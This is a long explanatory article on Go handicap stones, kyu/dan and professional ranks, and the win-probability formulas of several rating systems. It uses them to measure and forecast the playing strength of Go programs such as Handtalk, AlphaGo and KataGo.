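# Go handicaps and ranks as a scale for measuring and projecting machine playing strength

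## Handicap stones, ranks and ratings in Go

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China and is most popular in China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. It has a natural way to state how much stronger one player is than another, which most games of skill lack. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins, and the number of stones that makes the game even measures the gap. Ranks use the same unit, so a player two grades below the opponent should need about two stones. Computer programs have played people with these handicaps since the 1980s, so their results can be placed on the human scale, which runs from complete beginner to the best professionals.

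### Komi and handicap stones

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures and removes an opposing stone, or a connected string of them, by filling every empty point next to it. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with the higher score wins, regardless of the margin.

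Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation called komi, a number of points added to White's score at the end. The American Go Association's *Official AGA Rules of Go* (1991) set komi at 7.5 points, while Japanese and Korean rules use 6.5. The half point prevents draws. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* puts the value of moving first at about 7 points, based on experience.

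When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black. In the smallest handicap, Black moves first and White gets only half a point of komi. Players call this a one-stone game, although Black starts with no extra stones on the board. In handicaps of two or more stones, Black places the stones before White makes the first move. By custom they go on the star points, which are nine marked intersections. Two stones go on diagonally opposite corner points, four on all the corner points, and nine on every star point. The American Go Association has no standard placement for more than nine stones. Larger handicaps are seldom needed, though some early matches against programs used them.

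### Kyu, dan and professional grades

A beginner starts at about 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next grade up is 1 dan, and dan numbers then rise, usually to 7 dan for amateurs and to 9 dan on some servers. The handicap in stones is the difference in grade. In the British Go Association's examples, a 4 dan gives three stones to a 1 dan and seven to a 4 kyu. Players one grade apart play a one-stone game, and players of the same grade play an even game with komi.

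Certified professionals hold separate grades, 1p to 9p, which are much less than one stone apart. The British Go Association puts a 1p at about the level of a 7 dan amateur, and a 9p at the level of a 9 dan amateur "if such a player existed". The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* also starts its professional scale at 7 dan. By this measure, some 38 grades separate a 30 kyu beginner from a top professional. Nobody plays 38-stone games, so the scale rests on a chain of comparisons between players of fairly similar strength.

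No world body calibrates ranks across Go associations and servers. *Go, Baduk, Weiqi* lists one amateur's ranks as 2 kyu with the European federation, 1 kyu with the American association, 1 dan on the online servers KGS and OGS, and 4 dan on the Chinese server Fox, a range of five grades. Groups of players who rarely play each other develop their own standards. Even within Europe, the European Go Federation warns that national ranking systems differ enough to weaken the correspondence between its ratings and players' grades. A program can gain a grade or two by changing servers, so a claim that it has "reached 3 dan" means little without the name of the ranking system.

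### What a stone is worth

Handicaps also have a value in points. *Table* (antti, 2020), a post on a Go teaching site, gives the simplest derivation. Suppose that a komi of 6.5 points makes the game exactly even, and that Black passes on the first turn. White now moves first, so for the game to be fair, Black would have to receive the 6.5 points of komi instead of White. That transfer would change the score difference by 13 points. The pass therefore lost Black 13 points, and a move at the start of the game is worth twice komi.

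A one-stone game gives Black only half of that. Black would have moved first anyway, and gains nothing except the komi that White gives up. The second stone is different: it has the same effect as a pass by White, so it adds a full move, and so does every stone after it. A handicap of n stones is therefore worth about n − ½ moves, or

(n − ½) × 13 points.

KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human player, allows a check because it estimates the lead in points as well as the chance of winning. psygo's *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* records the program's estimate of Black's lead at each handicap, with White receiving half a point of komi. antti instead raised White's komi until KataGo's evaluation was even.

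| Stones | Value in moves | At 13 points a move | Estimated lead (psygo) | Komi for an even game (antti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | – |
| 2 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 45.5 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 64 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 92 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 97.5 | 96 | 108 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 110.5 | 107.3 | 122.5 |

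The simple formula stays within about three points of the first set of estimates at every handicap. The second set is higher, at a little over 14 points for each added stone. KataGo's estimates are less reliable when one side is very far ahead, as in the bottom rows. A reader's comment under antti's table cites a 1969 book by Haruyama and Nagahara that put nine stones at about 140 points, based on games between professionals, which would make a stone worth more than 16 points. Thirteen points per stone is therefore a rough figure. The steps are also slightly unequal. The fourth stone adds the most in both sets, probably because it takes the last open corner.

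In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won the match two games to one. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a news report on the deciding game, put Shin's starting lead at 18.5 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed about the match (Lantz, in *go lives*), counted the handicap as one and a half passes, as above.

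Because of the missing half stone, traditional handicaps are not additive. In antti's example, players A and B win equally often when A takes White and gives up komi, so the gap between them is worth 6.5 points. The same holds for B and C, so the gap between A and C should be 13 points. But A is two grades above C, and the traditional handicap for two grades is two stones, which are worth 19.5 points. C therefore gets 6.5 points too many.

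A grade can instead be defined as one full move, worth 13 points. The traditional handicap is then always half a stone too small, which favours the stronger player. The server Pandanet concluded that one stone per rank slightly favoured White in its own games, and it now splits each rank in two. Players half a rank apart play without komi, a gap of 1.5 ranks calls for two stones, and a gap of 8.5 calls for nine. For the whole-rank gaps in between, White gives Black 5.5 points of komi. The European Go Federation made the same correction in the rating rules it used until 2021, where a handicap of H stones offset H − 0.5 grades. Older records need some care because handicap conventions varied. The British Go Journal's *Handicaps in a Japanese Go Club* (1971) compared a Tokyo club's handicaps with those that British players had used until two years earlier, and the British ones were half a stone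 larger for the same difference in grade.

The half-stone correction describes points on the board well but fits the results of human games only loosely. Mori (2016), in *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, analysed 895,050 games from KGS, a server whose default handicap rises by one stone whenever the difference in grade rises by one. Mori compared games just on either side of each rise, in which the players' strengths were nearly the same but the handicaps differed. Removing komi lowered White's chance of winning by 25 to 30 percentage points. Going from there to two stones lowered it by another 30 to 45, and the third stone by another 20 to 30. The first step is smaller than the second, as it should be if it is only half a stone, but it is clearly more than half the size. The third step should equal the second but is smaller. Mori suggests that this is because White can still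 take a corner against three stones, just as against two.

### Elo ratings

The other common scale comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, designed it to turn the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If two players are rated 2200 and 2000, d is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and P is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the stronger player should win about three games in four. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for an upset than for an expected win, so over many games the ratings move towards values that predict the results. Unlike traditional handicaps, Elo differences add up by construction. A third player 200 points below the second is 400 below the first, and the formula gives the first a 91% chance of beating the third,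 though real players' results may not match this. Some Go federations also express grades as rating points, 100 to a grade in Europe, but they use their own formulas, and their points are not interchangeable with Elo points.

An Elo rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no predictions. Programs that play only each other can have very precise ratings that don't show how they would do against a person. A handicap, by contrast, physically changes the game. A two-stone handicap was the same in 1987 as in 2026, and any two players can test whether it evens their game by playing only each other. Its effect on the chance of winning is less constant, since one stone tends to count for more between strong players than between weak ones. Grades combine the two systems, taking their unit from the handicap and a player's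 position from results against a particular group of people.

Handicaps have a further advantage when the gap in strength is large. At a difference of 800 Elo points, the weaker player should win about one game in a hundred. That player would almost certainly lose every game of a short match without handicap, just as they would at a difference of 1,200. Programs were in this position against strong players for most of their history. Enough handicap stones make the chances nearly even, so a handful of games can give some indication of the size of the gap.

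### From handicaps to a forecast

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987 and passed the best human player in 2017. During those roughly thirty years, an observer could have recorded their progress and tried to extrapolate it. To measure a program's strength, one finds a dated game between a leading program and a person of known rank, then counts down from that rank by the value of the handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* does this for public games since 1989. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals in Taiwan, whom the page counts as amateur 6 dan, each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, the leading program of the day. One won and two lost. Eleven stones are worth about ten and a half grades, which places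 Handtalk near 6 kyu. With enough such points, one can plot strength against time and extend the line to the level of the best professionals, about 9 dan on the amateur scale, to estimate when programs will beat them.

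## Turning a handicap or a rank gap into a winning chance

Handtalk won two of its three games at eleven stones, so it may have needed slightly fewer. To estimate how many fewer, a forecaster needs a rule that relates a gap in strength, counted in stones or grades, to a chance of winning. The same rule can also convert a gap into a chance, such as the chance that a program two grades below a champion would win an even game. Go associations and servers all have such rules because they calculate ratings from game results. Every rule gives equal players a 50% chance and raises the stronger player's chance towards 100% as the gap widens, but the rules differ greatly in how fast. In an even game between a 1 dan and a 1 kyu, the 1 dan's chance is 60% by one of the rules below and 83% by another.

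### The European formula

On the European scale an average 1 dan has a rating of 2100, and each grade is 100 points. Since 2021 the European Go Federation (EGF) has calculated the chance that a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r₂) − β(r₁))), with β(r) = −7 ln(3300 − r).

Substituting β removes the exponential. The odds on the first player, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are then

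((3300 − r₂) / (3300 − r₁))⁷.

A 1 dan (2100) has odds of (1300/1200)⁷, or 1.75 to 1, against a 1 kyu (2000), which is a 64% chance of winning. A 7 dan (2700) has odds of (700/600)⁷, or 2.94 to 1, against a 6 dan (2600), which is 75%. The 100-point gap gives the 7 dan a bigger advantage because it is a larger fraction of the distance to 3300. That rating, which would be 13 dan, is the formula's upper limit because a player who reached it would never lose.

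An Elo difference is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the stronger player's odds of winning. By this formula, the one-grade gap between 1 kyu and 1 dan in the European system is 97 Elo points, and the gap between 6 dan and 7 dan is 187.

A handicap counts as a shift in one player's rating. The federation's description of the 2021 formula doesn't specify a shift, but the one it used earlier, half a grade less than the number of stones, can be used with the new curve. Suppose a 5 dan (2500) gives three stones to a 2 dan (2200). The handicap adds 250 points to Black's rating, so Black plays as if rated 2450. White's odds are (850/800)⁷, or 1.53 to 1, so White should win 60% of such games. Lowering White's rating by 250 points, instead of raising Black's, gives 58%, because the same rating gap affects the odds less at lower ratings.

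When the federation changed the formula, it recalculated its whole database back to 1996, so a European rating quoted in a 2010 article may differ from the one the database now shows for the same player and date.

### KGS and the American Go Association

KGS's *Rating System Math* measures the gap directly in grades. The chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Rank_B − Rank_A))).

The constant k sets how much a difference of one grade affects the chance of winning. KGS varies k with the strength of the players, but its explanation of the formula gives no values. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016), a page that collects estimates of the Elo value of a stone, lists KGS at 226 Elo points a grade from 2 dan upwards and 148 from 30 kyu to 5 kyu. These correspond to k = 1.3 and k = 0.85, so the stronger of two players one grade apart should win 79% of even games in the first range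 and 70% in the second.

The 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol that year, also used KGS for its conversion. The caption of its main comparison of programs puts one grade at 230 Elo points, which again gives 79%, but Labelle noticed that the axis of the same chart implies only about 160. Labelle also calculated the value of a stone from the paper's results for other programs with four handicap stones. White received komi in those games, which makes four stones the right handicap for a gap of three grades, so Labelle divided the Elo differences by three. This gave 153 points a stone between 2 and 6 dan on KGS, and about 187 between 6 and 10 dan. The 230 points in the caption are therefore at the high end of what the paper supports.

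To rate a handicap game, KGS subtracts one grade from White's rank for each stone and adjusts further if komi differs from its normal value. It then chooses the rank that makes all of a player's results most probable, with less weight on older games and on games against opponents whose ranks are uncertain.

The American Go Association (AGA) also counts in grades but uses a different curve. Its rating program, in the file *collection.cpp*, takes White's lead in rating, subtracts the value of the handicap, divides by a constant σ and reads the chance of winning from a normal distribution:

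P = Φ((R_W − R_B − h) / σ).

Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from the mean. In the file *test-game.cpp*, from a test version of the code by Waldron (2010), σ is 1.04 grades at every level and handicap. With a gap of one grade and no handicap, the stronger player's chance of winning is Φ(0.96), or 83%, equivalent to a gap of 278 Elo points.

Waldron set h to 0.5 for a one-stone game and to the number of stones for larger handicaps, then subtracted 0.1 for each point of komi. This applies the half-stone correction only to one-stone games, so a player who gives three stones without komi to an opponent three grades weaker has an expected result of exactly 50%. The komi term also implies that a grade is worth only ten points on the board. An older set of constants, which Waldron left in the file as a comment, uses 0.0757 grades per point of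 komi, or 13.2 points per grade, which is very close to the value of a move derived from komi.

The choice between the KGS curve and a normal curve matters little for small gaps. In Labelle's example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C 94.1% of the time under the KGS type of curve and 95.4% under the normal one. The curves differ more at larger gaps. A player three grades weaker should win one even game in 50 by the KGS constant for dan players, but only about one in 500 by the AGA's.

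Two conventions can mislead anyone working from AGA records. Under the AGA (2009) specification for tournament software, kyu ratings are negative, dan ratings are positive, and no ratings exist between −1 and 1, so players rated 1.3 and −1.4 are 0.7 grades apart, not 2.7. The default tournament handicap is also one stone less than the rounded difference in rating, so White should win clearly more than half of those games.

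### The Online Go Server

The Online Go Server (OGS) uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. If μ is a player's rating and μⱼ and φⱼ are the opponent's rating and uncertainty, the chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(φⱼ)(μ − μⱼ))), with g(φ) = 1 / √(1 + 3φ²/π²).

One unit of μ equals 173.7 displayed rating points, which are the same size as Elo points. The factor g pulls the prediction towards 50% when the opponent's rating is uncertain. With an uncertainty of 120 points, for example, g is 0.93, so a lead of 70 points counts as 65.

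A second formula turns ratings into grades. According to OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020), the server had since 2017 used

rank = 31.25 × ln(rating / 850),

where 30 stands for 1 dan and 29 for 1 kyu. Each grade multiplies the rating by about 1.033. A 1 kyu then has about 2150 points and a 1 dan about 2220, and a 70-point lead is worth a 60% chance. OGS has since changed the constants to 23.15 and 525, which raises the value of this grade to about 81 points, or 61%.

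In the design for the next version of the OGS rating system, each extra handicap stone is worth 12 points and fair komi is 6 points under territory scoring. In a two-stone game with half a point of komi, Black gets one extra stone and gives 5.5 points less than fair komi. Together these are worth 17.5 points, or 1.46 grades, which is the half-stone correction calculated from points.

For each of the four rules, the table gives the stronger player's chance of winning an even game between players one grade apart, with the equivalent in Elo points in brackets.

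| Rule | 10 kyu v 11 kyu | 1 dan v 1 kyu | 7 dan v 6 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGF, 2021 | 58% (54) | 64% (97) | 75% (187) |
| KGS | 70% (148) | between 70% and 79% | 79% (226) |
| AGA | 83% (278) | 83% (278) | 83% (278) |
| OGS, 2017 constants | 57% (51) | 60% (70) | 62% (85) |

A grade is meant to equal one stone in all four systems, so the rows should agree much better than they do. Labelle considers the AGA's constant clearly too high for weak players. He also found the EGF's pre-2021 curve too flat to fit the federation's own results from 2006 to 2015.

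Errors in the ratings explain some of the spread. If two players appear to be one grade apart, the true gap may be half a grade or two grades, and averaging over these possibilities brings the stronger player's expected score closer to 50%. Board papers of the AGA (2019) give a median uncertainty of 0.45 grades for an active member's rating, so the gap between two such players is uncertain by 0.45 × √2, or 0.64 grades. If σ is 1.04 for a gap known exactly, including this uncertainty lowers the stronger player's chance at a one-grade gap from 83% to 79%. A curve fitted to published ratings will therefore be flatter than one that describes true strength, and the difference grows as the ratings get noisier.

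### Players whose strength changes

Ratings also become inaccurate when a player improves quickly, as programs did. The EGF adds or subtracts points after each tournament, and it lets weaker players' ratings move faster. The multiplier on an unexpected result is about 50 at 11 kyu, 18 at 1 dan and 6 at 7 dan. But this kind of system cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier rating.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, designed a rating system that can revise a player's rating using later games between other players. *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers, A and B, who play many games against each other and none against anyone else. The results show which of them is stronger but not how either compares with other players. When A later plays established opponents and A's rating changes, B's rating should change too, but most systems leave it where it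 was. Versions of a program that mainly play each other are in the same position, and one version's games against people should inform the ratings of all of them.

Whole-History Rating keeps the ordinary Elo formula for a single game but gives each player a separate rating for every day on which they played. It assumes that strength drifts at random between those days. The variance of the change, which is the average of its square, grows in proportion to the time elapsed:

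variance of R(t₂) − R(t₁) = w² × |t₂ − t₁|.

The method then finds the rating curves, for all players at once, that make the recorded results and the assumed drift jointly most probable. Coulom got the best predictions with w² = 14 Elo² per day, which implies a typical change of about 71 Elo points over a year (√(14 × 365)). This assumption makes a gain of several hundred points in a year very unlikely, so if a player who improves that much has few recorded games, the method will smooth away part of the improvement.

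Coulom tuned the method on 726,648 even games from KGS and tested it on 2,331,757 later ones. It picked the winner in 55.8% of the test games, a small but real improvement over 55.1% for ordinary Elo and 55.5% for Glicko. All the percentages are low because the server pairs players of similar strength, which makes most games hard to predict. A method that assumed players' strength never changed reached 55.7%, probably because most of the games came from experienced players, whose strength is stable.

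The published version does not handle handicaps or komi, and it assumes that experts and beginners change at the same rate. Both would need fixing before the method could rate a program that plays people at several different handicaps. Because the method uses the whole history of games, a rating for 2008 calculated in 2016 reflects eight years of games that had not yet been played in 2008. A fair test of an old forecast has to recalculate the ratings from the games available on the date of the forecast.

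### What game records show

The rules differ so much that actual win rates are worth checking. Simply comparing games with and without handicaps doesn't work. In the KGS games that Mori collected, White won more often when Black had more stones, because the players who gave many stones were much stronger than their opponents.

Mori avoids this problem by comparing games on either side of each rise in the handicap. Suppose that a 1 dan plays the weakest 1 dan on the server and then the strongest 1 kyu. The two opponents are almost equally strong, but the game against the 1 dan is even, and in the other the 1 kyu takes Black without normal komi. Over many such pairs, a difference in White's results must come from the handicap. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is close to a randomised experiment, provided that nothing else changes abruptly at the border between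 two grades.

To find players, Mori noted who was logged in to the server's English-language room at four times on one day in May 2014, and added the 100 top-rated accounts. The games ran from March 2013 to May 2014 and involved 47,348 players, including opponents. KGS showed a player's position within a grade only as a line on a graph, so Mori read the positions from the pixels of the images. The estimates exclude the 2.9% of games in which the position read this way contradicted the handicap.

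Across the different handicaps, one additional step typically lowered White's chance by about 30 percentage points. A fall from 65% to 35% is equivalent to 215 Elo points. For a full stone in a nearly even game, the rules predict these falls:

| Rule | Predicted fall in White's chance |
|---|---|
| EGF, near 1 dan | 14 points |
| KGS, 5 kyu and below | 21 points |
| KGS, 2 dan and above | 31 points |
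| AGA | 37 points |

The KGS constant for dan players fits best, and the European curve looks much too flat for these games. But the estimates pool players of all levels, so they don't show whether a stone matters more between strong players. None of the curves fits them closely, either. Removing komi is worth half a stone, and the KGS constant predicts a fall of 16 points for that, but Mori found a fall of 25 to 30. The estimate for the fourth stone ranges from 20 to 50 points because few games involved such large handicaps.

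OGS tested a different prediction, that a handicap equal to the rank gap should work about equally well whatever the size of the gap. It used 9.08 million rated games in which both players' ratings were fairly certain and the handicap suited the gap. Black's results in 19-by-19 games, based on the server's overall ratings, were as follows.

| Stones | Games | Black won | Expected from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
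| Even game | 1,153,975 | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 174,901 | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 112,097 | 42.2% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 40,081 | 42.7% | 48.8% |

OGS plotted Black's win rate at each handicap next to a similarly calculated rate from the European database. A steady rise or fall as the handicap increased would mean that the grades were too close together or too far apart. The OGS line was fairly flat except for a dip at nine stones, and several other formulas for converting ratings into grades did no better.

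The pattern did not hold at the lowest and highest ranks. Between 30 and 25 kyu, Black won unexpectedly often with larger handicaps. OGS suggested that White players at this level don't yet know how to play against handicap stones, and that blunders matter more than a few extra stones. At 6 dan and above, Black won 54% of one-stone games, 70% of two-stone games and 77% of three-stone games in a version of the analysis that used only 19-by-19 ratings. But there were only 257 of these games, and Black's extra wins came entirely from blitz. At normal speeds Black won 40% of the 76 one-stone games, about the same as at other levels.

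### Why White wins more than half

White won about 57% of the OGS handicap games, as expected from the traditional handicap. That handicap is half a stone too small, as shown earlier, so White keeps an advantage of half a grade. On the European curve, that advantage gives White a 57% chance of winning near 1 dan.

The OGS figures allow a rough check on the size of the advantage. Black scored worse than the ratings predicted, by the equivalent of about 40 Elo points. A grade was worth 50 to 70 points on the server between 10 kyu and 1 dan, where most of the games were, so Black was short by 0.6 to 0.8 grades. The missing half stone accounts for most of that. OGS's explanation was that Black receives a stone only for each full grade of difference. If two players are 1.9 grades apart and Black gets one stone, White also keeps the remaining 0.9 of a grade.

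A program that scores 43% against people as Black at the traditional handicap is therefore playing at its grade. A forecaster who expected 50% would rate it about half a grade too low.

### How accurate are large handicaps?

Programs of the 1980s and 1990s often needed nine stones or more, so it matters whether such games measure strength as well as two-stone games do. Rating systems differ on this. KGS warns that the value of a handicap is probably not proportional to the number of stones beyond the first few. In *Oddities in KGS ranking system*, the forum user uPWarrior worked out an example of what proportionality implies. If a 7 dan gives a 2 dan five stones and 6.5 points, the KGS formula makes the game even, and a sixth stone raises Black's chance of winning to 79%. uPWarrior found this implausible because each further stone should have less effect than the one before.

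French ratings give games with large handicaps little weight. In *Revised European go ratings*, the Dutch player Dave de Vos (gennan) writes that a game with H stones has a weight of 1 − H/10, and that if White loses, the change in White's rating is multiplied by the same factor again. At nine stones the weight is 0.1, and a loss lowers White's rating by one hundredth of the normal amount. OGS has worked on a milder version, which adds uncertainty to the opponent's rating as the handicap grows. The AGA's older constants had a similar effect, with σ rising from 1.14 at two stones to 1.44 at nine. If the handicap was one grade too small, White was expected to win 81% of games at two stones and 76% at nine.

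De Vos proposed a revision of the European system that keeps full weight for every handicap. gennan had reconstructed the European Go Federation's ratings from its game history to correct problems in them, and argued that handicap games keep the scale calibrated across large rank gaps. Without them, small errors can accumulate along the chain of even games that connects a 15 kyu to a 3 dan. The federation says it rates handicap games for much the same reason, to keep ratings in line with grades.

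Two kinds of error explain part of this disagreement. Games at nine stones may be more erratic, in which case it makes sense to give them less weight, and playing more of them also helps. But the ninth stone may also be worth more or less than a grade on average, and playing more games won't correct that error. The evidence on this is mixed. Mori found that White's chance of winning tended to rise with the handicap, so large handicaps were too small, while the OGS win rates were nearly flat up to eight stones. A systematic error also grows with the handicap. If a stone were worth 0.9 grades, a two-stone result would be wrong by 0.2 grades and an eleven-stone result by about one grade. An error of one grade would be serious in a tournament rating, but it is tolerable when measuring programs' progress from beginner to professional level, which required a gain of more than twenty grades.

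### Choosing between stones and Elo points

Stones are a safer unit than Elo points for long distances on the human scale, because the conversion between them is so uncertain. The gap from 2 dan to 7 dan is five grades in every system, but in Elo points it is about 400 by the OGS constants of 2017, 740 by the European formula and 1,130 by the KGS constant. A forecaster who measured a program's progress at 100 Elo points a year would therefore project that it needs four, seven or eleven years to climb from 2 dan to 7 dan, depending on the conversion. Recording progress in stones from the start avoids having to choose one.

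Handicap stones also measure a strength gap best when the handicap is close to right. If a program takes four stones from a professional and wins five games out of ten, the handicap matches the gap under every rule, apart from the half-stone correction. If it wins seven out of ten, the forecaster has to convert the surplus wins into stones, and the rules give different answers. The surplus is worth about half a grade by the AGA rule, two thirds by the KGS constant for dan players, and one and a half by the European formula near 1 dan. A match organiser can reduce this disagreement by changing the handicap after one-sided results until the scores are nearly level.

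Elo points are a better unit than stones for winning chances in even games. A forecast that a program will beat a champion in a match needs a probability for each game, and "half a stone stronger" doesn't supply one. If the program has a 64% chance in each game, for example, it has a 75% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Elo also suits comparisons between two versions of a program, which can play thousands of even games and reveal differences far smaller than a stone. To convert such an improvement into human grades, the forecaster should use the Elo value of a grade at the program's own level. On the European curve, 50 Elo points could be most of a grade at 10 kyu but only about a quarter of one at 7 dan.

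## Correcting for compression at high ranks

A forecast of when programs will match the best professionals has to end between amateur 6 dan and 9p, where grades and ratings are hardest to interpret. Go players often say that strength is "compressed" in this range. They use the word for three separate effects, which don't all shift a forecast in the same direction.

Professional grades are less than a stone apart. A 6p is only a quarter to a third of a stone stronger than a 5p, so a forecaster who counts each professional grade as a full stone overstates a program's distance from the top and predicts too late a date for reaching it.

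A stone also changes the chance of winning more between strong players than between weak ones, so counting stones understates the Elo gap between strong players. If programs gain Elo points at a steady rate, their progress in stones will slow as they get stronger, and a straight-line projection in stones will put professional strength too early. The projection needs no correction if they gain stones at a steady rate.

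Every system also has a top grade, which hides differences in strength among the players who hold it. A program that gains two stones after reaching a server's top rank appears to have stalled, so a forecast based on its rank will be too late. The world champion and a 70-year-old former title contender can both hold the top professional rank, 9p, so a forecaster who uses 9p as the target may expect programs to beat the champion earlier than they will.

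### The old professional handicaps

The narrow grades come from Japan, where professionals used to play each other with handicaps. The nine grades were meant to fit within three stones. Komi did not exist, so the smallest adjustment was to vary how often the weaker player took Black. The last column of the table averages the value of each handicap, counting Black without komi as half a move and White without komi as minus half a move.

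| Difference in grade | Weaker player's handicap | Average value in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black and White in turn | 0 |
| 1 | Black in two games out of three | 0.17 |
| 2 | Black in every game | 0.5 |
| 3 | Two stones in one game out of three, otherwise Black | 0.83 |
| 4 | Two stones in two games out of three, otherwise Black | 1.17 |
| 5 | Two stones | 1.5 |
| 6 | Three stones in one game out of three, otherwise two | 1.83 |
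| 7 | Three stones in two games out of three, otherwise two | 2.17 |
| 8 | Three stones | 2.5 |

After the first step, each grade adds a third of a move. Players also thought in these units. Takagawa Kaku, a leading professional of the 1950s, once let slip that Go Seigen, the strongest player of the time, was "one-third of a stone" stronger.

From the 1920s, a ranking tournament called the Oteai kept grades tied to results at these handicaps. Japan replaced it in 2004 with promotion by wins, titles and prize money. In *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI*, a discussion started by Elom0 (2022), the player kvasir says that a Japanese professional grade was originally worth half an amateur grade, and later a third. In kvasir's view, professional grades have had no relation to handicaps since the Oteai ended.

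### Promotion without demotion

A Japanese professional can now rise in several ways. Promotion on wins alone takes about 190 wins to get from 1p to 5p and about 280 to reach 6p, according to a reply to ez4u in *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?*. Qualifying for one of the main title leagues brings immediate promotion to 7p, and winning titles can lead directly to 8p or 9p. John Power, Japan correspondent for the American Go Association's E-Journal, describes another route, open each year to the top prize-money earners from 1p to 6p.

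Statista's *Number of professional Go players in Japan as of March 2024* notes that players keep a rank for life and that promotion depends partly on seniority, so they accumulate in the high grades. However, in a chart that ez4u posted, Japanese professionals on average stop improving at about 30, hold steady until about 40 and then decline. A 9p grade therefore shows that someone was once very strong, or played well for a long time.

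The ratings discussed by ez4u show how much this matters. An anonymous enthusiast calculates them from professional games, on a scale where a lead of 1.0 means a 75% chance of winning and a lead of 2.0 means 90%. In March 2015 Iyama Yuta, aged 25, led the Japanese list with 9.515, while Takagi Shoichi, aged 71, had 6.675. Both were 9p, but the difference of 2.84 gives Iyama a 96% chance of winning an even game.

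A low grade can also understate a player's strength. In January 2015, 27 of Japan's 50 top-rated professionals were 9p, but three were 2p and one was 1p. *The strength differences between professional levels is* (Uberdude, 2016) cites Kyo Kagen, a 16-year-old 2p who had an 83% chance of beating the average 9p. The 5p players had the lowest average rating, probably because strong young professionals skip the middle grades or pass through them quickly.

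The smaller European system has similar anomalies. On the European Go Federation's 2026 list, Pavol Lisý, a 2p, is rated 2751, almost the same as Mateusz Surma, a 4p (2753), and well above Ali Jabarin, a 3p (2693). A professional opponent's grade is therefore weak evidence of strength, and a rating from the date of the game is much better.

### Estimates of the spacing

Older records often give only a player's grade, so a forecaster needs a way to place professional grades on the amateur scale. The Nihon Ki-in, the main Japanese professional association, lists the two sets of ranks side by side and calls the professional ones "incomparably stronger", but it doesn't offer a conversion. Three other organisations or sites give figures.

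| Mapping | 1p in amateur dan | 9p in amateur dan | Stones per professional grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Go Association | 7 | 9 | 0.25 |
| computer-go.info | 6⅓ | 9 | 0.33 |
| European Go Federation | 7 | 9.4 | 0.30 |

Nick Wedd, who runs computer-go.info, assumed the values in the second row, which preserve the spacing of the old handicaps. Wedd also counted a Korean "1-gup" as one professional grade below 1p, which makes it amateur 6 dan. The European values are ratings converted to grades, with 1p at 2700 and each further professional grade adding 30 points. The federation calls its professional scale provisional.

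The three mappings agree fairly well about 9p but differ by two thirds of a stone about 1p. New professionals in China and Korea also became much stronger as competition for places increased from the late 1990s, so a mapping that suits games from 1990 may not suit games from 2015. Elom0 puts a new Korean 1p at about 2800 on the European scale (8 dan), about 2.5 stones below the fourth-best player in the world. Elom0's estimates of that gap are rough, because they ranged from 1.5 to 3 stones and relied partly on handicap games played by one veteran, Seo Bong-soo. If they are approximately right, Wedd's mapping would underrate a modern Korean 1p by more than a stone.

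### The rising value of a stone

To measure what a stone is worth between strong players, Ootakamoku (2013), in *Analysis on pro game winning probabilities*, looked for pairs who had played each other several times at different handicaps. Old professional games in which two players alternated colours without komi are useful for this. Each player is half a move ahead as Black and half a move behind as White, so the difference between a player's results with the two colours gives the effect of one full move without relying on grades.

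Ootakamoku fitted a simple rule in which the weaker player's chance starts at 50% and shrinks by a constant factor x for each stone of difference d:

P(weaker player wins) = 0.5 × x^d.

For high-dan games on KGS, x was 0.3847, so a player one stone stronger should win 80.7% of even games. A collection of 60,000 professional games gave a higher figure.

| Stronger by | KGS high-dan games | European 7 dan games | Professional games |
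|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 80.7% | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| 2 stones | 92.5% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| 3 stones | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.8% |

Ootakamoku's first result for professionals was 95.6% at one stone, which looked too high. The program had assumed that White moved first in old games recorded without a handicap. The corrected figure of 85.8% is more plausible and corresponds to 312 Elo points, compared with 249 for the KGS games. It is still an amateur's calculation, posted on a forum without error margins.

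The change is much larger over the whole range of amateur play. In the European tournament results that Ootakamoku quotes, a player two grades stronger wins 60% of games at 9 kyu, 66.7% at 1 dan and 92.5% at 7 dan. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) reports an analysis by S. Ravera that shows the same pattern. Ravera calculated the lead in European rating points that gives a player a 75% chance of winning. That chance corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, and the last column divides 191 by the number of grades.

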